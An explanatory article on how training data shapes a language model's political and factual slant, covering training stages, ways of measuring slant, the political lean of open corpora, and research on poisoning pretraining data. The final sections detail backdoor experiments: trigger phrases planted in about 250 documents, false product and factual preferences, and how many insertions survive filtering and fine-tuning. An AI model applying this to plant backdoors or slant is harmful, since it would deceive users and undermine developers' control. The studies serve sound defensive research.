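# How much training data it takes to shift a language model's political or factual slant

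## How models are trained, and how slant and data are measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its answers on public questions often show a slant, which is a consistent tendency to favour one political position, or to assert or favour one factual claim over its rivals. For example, one model's answers may favour higher taxes whenever the subject comes up, while another's may treat a disputed claim about history as settled. Much of a model's slant comes from the text that developers use in training, so researchers study slant by adding or changing some of that text and comparing the model's answers before and after. The amount of text needed to shift a model's slant depends heavily on the stage of training. Published figures are also hard to compare because researchers measure both slant and text in several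 ways.

### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes the data for every stage of training its Olmo models, so they are a convenient guide to how much data training takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training starts with pretraining, by far the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The Olmo 3 models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards. Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model the same size as the larger Olmo 3, was trained on about six times as many.

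The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, write it as a sum over the tokens of a text. Divided by the number of tokens L, it becomes an average:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds one bit to the sum; at one in a thousand, it adds about ten. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the same text would add fewer bits. The formula has no term for truth or fairness, so a false sentence affects the loss in the same way as a true one. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce only small adjustments, so a text usually changes the model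 less on its tenth pass than on its first.

Olmo 3 then went through two shorter training stages of the same kind. In the first, called midtraining, the developers used 100 billion tokens (under 2% of the pretraining amount) of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. In the second, they used another 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) to train the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Outside researchers often take a model at this point or later and give it more next-token training on documents they choose, which is called continued pretraining.

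Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using thousands or millions of examples rather than trillions of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with the answers it should give. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning version used about 2.27 million such examples, in two passes. Roughly two thirds of them concern mathematics or programming, so if a few thousand political examples were added to such a set, it might contain few others on the same subject. The developers generated many of the worked answers with Chinese models and, to guard against slant, filtered out those whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values".

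The next stage is preference training, in which each example is a pair of answers to one question, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs. Some developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Others, including Olmo's, train the model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal makes good ones more likely. Olmo 3 used about 100,000 prompts for this stage. For mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". No such program exists for a question about immigration policy, so a person or another model has to judge the answer.

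The amounts vary between models but are of the same order of magnitude. For OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model with one billion parameters, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists 51.5 billion midtraining tokens, 861,812 fine-tuning examples and 371,767 preference pairs. The model's two rounds of reinforcement learning used 29,689 and 7,499 prompts, with 16 answers sampled for each.

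### Slant and accuracy

Slant is separate from error. A model that gets dates wrong at random is inaccurate but has no slant, while a model that always gives the age of the Earth as 4.5 billion years is right and has a factual slant in the sense used here. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a test of this kind of slant, in which a researcher gave five leading models pairs of incompatible statements. One pair contrasted an Earth 4.5 billion years old with one 6,000 years old.

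Text can also be politically slanted without containing a false sentence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that one-sided framing or selective evidence can favour a side "even when individual facts are correct". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two sentences that report the same facts but leave different impressions: one says that a speech went down well but included controversial claims, and the other says that it included controversial claims but went down well.

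Phan and colleagues define bias as unequal treatment, so a strong opinion does not count as bias if the model applies the same standard to everyone. They give a model matching requests about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and compare the two answers. Anthropic also uses a paired method to test its Claude models. This definition of bias is narrower than slant. A model that openly and politely argued for socialism would have a slant, but it might still pass the test if it was just as helpful to people who wanted the case for capitalism.

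### Four ways to measure slant

The oldest method is the forced-choice questionnaire. Researchers commonly use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the model on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test takes little effort to run and gives scores that look comparable across models.

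In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models of the time and showed how much that number depends on the wording. Without an instruction to pick an option, even the most compliant model failed to choose one for about a quarter of the propositions, and several GPT models almost never chose. In most of the unusable answers that the researchers read, the model had argued both sides. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by adding a line that forced a choice, but the researchers doubted that a position obtained this way is the model's own.

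They then changed only the opening question, for instance from asking how the model "perceives" a proposition to asking it to "state" its opinion. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one, a larger distance than the test's own website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. This is probably because the model gives two options nearly equal probability on such items and the test records only the more probable one, so a trivial change in the prompt can flip the answer. Both models in this part of the study stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every wording, though the size of their lean varied.

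Newer models have the same weakness. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 versions of the test's set-up and found that instruction wording, language and answer format all shifted the result considerably, though most models' average result was still libertarian-left. This is less of a problem for experiments on training data, provided the researcher asks the same questions in the same words before and after training. Even so, a shift of one or two points under a single wording is weak evidence.

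A second method lets the model answer freely and gives the answers to a judge, who may be a person but is now usually another language model. OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 is a developer's version of this. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that run from a charged liberal phrasing through a neutral one to a charged conservative phrasing. The judge, OpenAI's own GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, looks for five faults:

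- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

Each answer receives a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it would not show whether new training data had moved a model from one side to the other. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all conversations, most of which aren't about politics, so it is little help in judging how ChatGPT answers political questions.

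Phan and colleagues note that judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, so they trained their model against one judge and tested it with another. They found that the judges ranked the models in the same order even where the scores differed.

Head-to-head comparison avoids part of this difficulty and suits training experiments well. The researcher puts the same questions to the changed and unchanged models, and a judge who does not know which model gave which answer decides which answer favours a given position more. If training had no effect, each model should win about half the time. A judge with a fixed lean will apply it to both answers, so much of the lean cancels out. The comparison does not measure where either model stands on the political spectrum, so a model that wins 80% of the comparisons as "more conservative" may still be to the left of centre.

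Any comparison of this sort also needs a baseline for chance variation, since a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, 160 American users put each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory served as the baseline. Answers with and without memory differed by roughly 0.1 points more than this on a seven-point scale, a real but very small effect.

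The fourth method measures the probability a model assigns to political statements. A researcher computes the model's loss on two rival statements, and a lower loss means a higher probability. Lerner and Yvon applied this method to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches, across ten models and 37 languages. On Portuguese parliamentary speeches, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had an average loss of 521 bits per text from the Socialist Party and 592 bits per text from the far-right party Chega. Every model assigned texts from nationalist parties the lowest probability of any party family.

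This method works on base models, whereas questionnaires work poorly on them because their answers vary so much with the phrasing. The results can be hard to interpret, since a model may give a text low probability for reasons other than disagreement, such as having seen little writing in that style or the text being full of unusual names. Length also affects the results, so Lerner and Yvon had to match the parties' texts for length before comparing them. Comparing pairs of statements that differ in a single word is more reliable than comparing whole speeches.

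Two reasonable measures of political slant can give different results for the same models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and asked nine of the leading ones to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referenda, the eight that answered often enough to analyse mostly agreed best with the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, since the questionnaire offered four options and the referenda two. Some of it was unrelated to left and right, as with Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate.

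### Four ways to count the data

Researchers can measure "how much data" in at least four ways. They can report the number of documents they added, those documents' share of all training tokens, their share of the training text on the topic, or the number of exposures, meaning the times the model trains on a given text or claim.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose someone plants 5,000 articles in a model's pretraining data, each 400 tokens long and each claiming once that a city's congestion charge has failed. The model trains on every article four times, which makes 8 million tokens of planted text in a run of 1 trillion tokens. The rest of the run contains 32 million tokens about the charge. The second column of figures shows the same planted articles in a run ten times as long, with ten times as much other text about the charge.

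| Way of counting | Run of 1 trillion tokens | Run of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exposures to the claim | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of all tokens | 0.0008% | 0.00008% |
| Share of text on the topic | 20% | about 2.4% |

In the first run, articles making the claim accounted for eight of every million training tokens and a fifth of everything the model saw on the subject, and either figure would be an accurate description. The model saw the claim 20,000 times but each article only four times, and repeating one text is not the same as presenting a claim in many different wordings. If the effect depends on the number of documents, the longer run would take no more of them to influence than the shorter one, but if it depends on their share of the data, the longer run would take ten times as many. That share also depends on the training stage. If 5,000 examples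 were placed among Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, they would be about 0.2% of them.

### Where public models lean now

Models already have a slant before anyone deliberately shifts them, and any experiment starts from that slant. In June 2026, Schaul tested six models for *The Washington Post* (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). The more than two dozen questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the answers of the models it tested (Harrison, 2025). Schaul asked for answers of at most 30 words, and a reporter marked each as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

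The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, which were limited to 30 words. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model that the right-wing network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. OpenAI and Google said that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. That is a fair complaint, since 30 words leave little space for a second view, but Gemini had the same limit. Gemini was less balanced on another measure. When Phan and colleagues compared how it treated paired left- and right-wing subjects, their judge gave it only 40.5% for consistent framing, barely above GPT-5.5's 38%.

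In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked newer models whom to vote for in 479 American elections, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. According to 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), when the models named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 91.7% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared in 23% of Grok's answers, so the result reflects both what the model learned in training and what it had just looked up.

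Slant was milder in longer texts about Swedish politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which used people's own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the American midterm elections, found almost no open partisanship. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice outright recommended how to vote. The judges did find some slant in which points an answer emphasised, and it moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was switched on.

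## The political content of training data and how closely models follow it

Most public models lean left, possibly because the text they learn from does too. Checking this requires measuring the political positions in both the training data and the model's answers. Few developers publish their data, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### How much of the data is political

Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models. For Olmo 3, they sampled the pretraining corpus (Dolma 3), the midtraining corpus (Dolmino 3) and the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For the other two families, they sampled RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl that supplied much of the text for Falcon 2, and the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus. They chose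 these families because their pretraining corpora do not overlap, so shared datasets could not explain any agreement between the corpora.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each sampled document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were prompted to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" against "estate tax"), the positions taken and what the text left out. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document counted as political. If one chose left and the other right, the document was given Gemma's label. On this American scale, "left" means a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive views. The scale misses other kinds of slant, such as that of Chinese state media, whose text also appears in web corpora.

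By this method, about 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora were political, compared with about 2.5% in the two post-training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining corpora, about 6.3 in the fine-tuning set and about 4.5 in the preference set. A document count is a poor guide to a preference set's effect, which depends on which answer in each pair the developers prefer.

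These ratios are uncertain because the classifiers make errors. On American news articles that experts had labelled by hand, each of the two models correctly labelled about half of the left-leaning articles and about 70% of the right-leaning ones. If the two together missed left- and right-leaning text at the same rates, a measured left-to-right ratio of 2 to 1 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.8 to 1. Each model also labelled about a tenth of the neutral news articles as political. Most neutral documents in a corpus, such as casual conversation or programming exercises, are easier to classify. Even so, with about 95% of documents neutral, an error rate of 1% on them would account for nearly a fifth of the 5.4% labelled political.

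Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting documents from 94 news outlets whose lean they knew from the hand-labelled articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. These figures support the direction of the imbalance but are a poor measure of its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning and the count included everything the outlets published. In the data for OLMo 2, a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text came from blogs, and a smaller share came from news outlets.

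The researchers then used a language model to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. Every corpus leaned left on all eight, though by very different amounts. The counts for RefinedWeb show how much the lean varied. The score in the last column is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum.

| Policy | Left-wing side | Support | Oppose | Score |
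|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | support | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | support | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | support | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | support | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | oppose | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | oppose | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | oppose | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
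| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | oppose | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The economic result may depend on the method. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, an older filtered web crawl that Google used for models such as T5 and PaLM, and found a strong left lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion but a fairly even balance on economic topics. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a software vendor's summary of that study, reports that 11 of the 15 topics (73%) leaned left and that texts on the free market leaned right, in support of it. In RefinedWeb, by contrast, opponents of free-market policy outnumbered supporters by almost three to one.

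Both corpora come from web crawls, so how the researchers selected documents probably explains part of the difference. Ceron and colleagues analysed documents that their classifier had labelled left or right, while the C4 study started from documents on each topic. An article that praised competition without partisan language might therefore count only in the C4 study.

### How closely the models match

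Ceron and colleagues asked each model about statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and scored its support for each of the eight policies. They then calculated the Pearson correlation, r, between the model's eight scores and the eight scores for its training data. This ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

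| Model | Data compared | r | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | fine-tuning set | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference training | preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B, final instruct version | preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
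| Falcon 2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B | the Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, partly because the model often failed to give a valid answer. Olmo 3's correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model and rose only slightly afterwards, so the researchers conclude that pretraining had already aligned the model's stances with its data.

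Studies with more topics found weaker correlations. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, at least 1,500 Americans had chosen between two positions in a survey. The researchers put the same choice to eight models 30 times, varying the wording and order. They also searched five pretraining corpora for documents on each case, by topic and by the names of the litigants, and used Llama 3 70B to score each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, for example, the Court ruled that employers may not fire people for being gay. The 87 usable documents on that case in Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo's corpus, scored 4.75 on average.

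The researchers had the exact pretraining corpus, Dolma, for only two models in the study, both versions of the first-generation OLMo 7B. The instruct version's answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and the supervised fine-tuned version's at 0.57. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 40% and 32% of the variation between cases. OwnYourAI gives a correlation of 0.56 between C4 and Llama 3.2 3B's answers, and 0.40 between C4 and Gemma 3 4B's, which is not statistically significant. Neither developer has published its full training data, so C4 is only a stand-in for it.

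Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with OLMo's post-training data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning set, and only 10 had any in the preference set, so this result does not rule out an effect from post-training.

### Why a high correlation proves little

The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only eight policies. The interval for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning is far too small to interpret. The data at every stage also leaned the same way, so we can't use the rise to separate the effects of the stages.

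The choice of policies raises the figures further. The left-wing position is to support four of the policies and oppose the other four. A model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight, whatever the balance of the documents on each one, would score +1 on four and −1 on four. Those scores would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table above. Falcon 2, which did train on RefinedWeb, reached 0.88. A correlation of this size therefore shows that the model and the data both lean left, but it is not evidence that the model leans further left on the policies where the data does.

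The correlation also doesn't show that the model took its stances from that particular corpus. The four pretraining corpora closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which was not part of its training data, must lie between about 0.84 and 0.91. Xu and colleagues measured such correlations directly and found that six of their eight models, including GPT-4o, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, although most had not trained on all three. The exceptions were T0 and the multilingual model BLOOMZ.

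The Supreme Court study offers some evidence that models' answers follow training data more closely than a shared left lean would explain. A shared lean alone should also have made the answers resemble those of Democratic voters. For most models they did not, and GPT-4o and both OLMo versions matched three of the corpora significantly better than they matched any group of respondents. The result for Llama 3 70B was less clear. Its answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and at 0.48 with Democrats, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

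One weakness is that Llama 3 70B both scored the documents and was one of the models tested. If language models share tendencies in interpreting these questions, such as favouring whichever position is phrased more agreeably, those tendencies could affect both the document scores and the models' answers. Human annotators' scores correlated with Llama's at 0.68, which is low enough to allow such an effect.

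None of these correlations comes from changing a pretraining corpus and retraining a model on it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that changing the data would shift a model in proportion. *From Data to Model in Bias* includes a fine-tuning test, but not a pretraining test, and concludes that bias in a web corpus can carry over into a model's answers.

### What a balanced corpus would take

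In the Dolma 3 sample of about 474,000 documents, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 7,900. Evening out the labels would take 7,900 more right-leaning documents, equal to 1.7% of the sample. If the same proportion held across a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens and the added documents were of average length, this would be about 100 billion tokens, as much as the smaller Olmo 3 model saw in all of midtraining. Removing the same number of left-leaning documents instead would need no new text. The true gap is probably larger, because the classifiers miss more left-leaning text than right-leaning text.

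A similar share of post-training data is far less text. In a sample of 193,447 fine-tuning examples for OLMo 2, an earlier classifier labelled 2,863 as left-leaning and 242 as right-leaning. Adding about 2,600 right-leaning examples, or 1.4% of the sample, would make the two counts equal.

Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would not necessarily produce a neutral model, because the totals can balance while individual issues do not. Balancing environmental protection in RefinedWeb would take 622 more documents against expanding it, while balancing migration would take only 46 more in favour of restrictive policy. Right-leaning web text also concentrates on different subjects from left-leaning text, including taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Adding more of it would give the model many more conservative arguments about guns but few about the climate.

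A count of documents also gives a short blog post the same weight as a long report, and a mild preference the same weight as a polemic. It leaves out the 95% of documents labelled neutral, some of which may still affect the model's answers. For example, a scientific article on rising temperatures may take no political side but still make a model more likely to support cutting emissions.

Even a corpus with perfectly matched arguments would mainly teach a base model to continue conservative text in a conservative voice and progressive text in a progressive one. Post-training partly determines which voice an assistant uses when someone asks for its view. For Olmo 3, the political examples at that stage were more one-sided than anything in pretraining.

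## Planted text in pretraining: a fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Evening out the political labels in Olmo 3's corpus would take about 100 billion tokens. That calculation assumes that a model's slant depends on each label's share of the corpus, in which case the amount of text needed to shift the model grows in proportion to the corpus. If a model instead picks up a claim or habit after a certain number of exposures, the amount needed stays roughly constant as the corpus grows.

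At current scales, the two predictions differ widely. A share of 0.001% is 120,000 tokens in a corpus of 12 billion and 59 million tokens in a corpus of 5.9 trillion, the size of Olmo 3's. To test the hypotheses, researchers train models from scratch on corpora with the same amount of planted text but different amounts of ordinary text. These experiments are expensive, so there are few of them and the models are small.

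### A response to a trigger phrase

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

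Each planted document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, so it expressed no opinion. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until its prompt contained the trigger phrase, and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to a uniform choice among 50 tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase as a success, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

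The attempt failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on the documents' share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest. In the runs with 500 planted documents, models of all sizes began to produce gibberish after training on about the same number of planted documents.

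Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger phrase. They took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were planted. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch of texts, and planted examples were somewhat less effective when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

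They also planted the language switch in fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number planted. As β rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. When n increases from 1,000 to 100,000, reaching any given success rate takes about five more planted examples, so the amount of clean data has a very small effect. Other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable outside the range tested.

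Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 examples meant to make the model adopt a persona when a prompt contained the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000 added, it appeared 72% of the time in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. The number of planted examples stayed the same while their share fell, so neither the number nor the share alone predicts the result. The type of clean data also mattered, since the persona almost never appeared in a related test that used general instruction data.

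Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says the findings are limited to simple backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The company says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The study also does not establish whether the gibberish response would survive post-training.

### Preferences between rivals

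An earlier experiment tested something closer to opinion. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. For one set of models, the planted texts were short dialogues in which a user asks an assistant to compare two rivals and the assistant always favours the same one. The researchers used 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the assistant was always wrong, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The preference didn't depend on a trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asked about the pair.

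For each pair, the researchers trained the models on 40 questions and tested them on another ten. The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted side with that of an answer favouring its rival. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts.

The planted 0.1% was 100 million tokens, or about a million tokens (0.001% of the corpus) for each of the 100 pairs. There were only 4,000 different training dialogues, each a few sentences long, so each probably appeared hundreds of times. Every model trained on the same amount of text with the same planted share, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share. Zhang and colleagues tried lower shares only for a gibberish trigger, which still worked at 0.001%.

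### Five model sizes and three shares

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) varied both the size of the corpus and the planted share. They reused three of the earlier product pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter from the web portion of Dolma 3. In each corpus, they planted 40 short questions and answers about one pair, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. In the main version, the labels "User" and "Assistant" marked each question and answer.

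Graf and colleagues tested each model on 20 new questions about its pair. They compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted side with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means a complete preference for the planted side. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on general chat and safety examples, with nothing planted, and repeated the test. The table gives the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

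| Parameters | Training tokens | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
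| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the lowest share, the shift in the base models grew from 3 points in the smallest to 11 in the largest. The largest trained on 20 times as much planted text at the same share, which suggests that the amount mattered more than the share. The next table compares models that trained on similar amounts of planted text at shares that differed by a factor of ten.

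| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 |

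In three of the four comparisons, the shifts are within two points of each other. In the fourth, at around half a million tokens, the model with the smaller share moved almost five points less. On the whole, the base models' preferences followed the number of planted tokens, as the gibberish response did. This evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues' because the models trained on larger corpora were also larger. A larger model may learn more from each exposure, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Graf and colleagues did not train one size of model on corpora of different lengths, which would settle the question.

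These figures involve many insertions. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% of 52 billion tokens is 520,000 tokens. The planted texts averaged about 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so there were about 10,000 insertions. With only 40 different texts, the model trained on each one about 260 times. The token total is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed, but it takes about 40 times as many insertions because the texts are so short.

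At a share of 0.1%, the same model trained on each text about 26,000 times, yet it shifted barely more than at 0.01%, presumably because it already predicted the texts well. Spreading the same number of tokens over thousands of different texts might have had more effect, but this experiment did not test that. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact in a finished model typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and more for implausible claims.

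The figure of 10,000 also includes only insertions that reached the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would get that far, so 10,000 would take nearly 8 million attempts. The 0.13% covers every step from the attempt to the finished corpus; the cleaning filters alone let through 5.5% of the texts that reached them. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a share of 0.001% would be more than a million insertions and would take about 900 million attempts, so far more attempts would be needed if the effect depends on the share of planted documents rather than their number. The estimate is based on one developer's published filters, and other developers' may be stricter or looser.

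Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, the claim that one product was better than another survived in 65% of documents, compared with about 1% for random characters. Preferences are therefore harder to remove from a corpus than random characters, though they affect the model less.

### How planted preferences fade

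Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At a planted share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. Across the three shares, the model with 1.3 billion parameters had shifted by 11 to 19 points before fine-tuning and by 2 to 3 points after it. Differences this small may be due to chance. The researchers report no margins of error, and at 709 million parameters the largest amount of planted text left the smallest shift.

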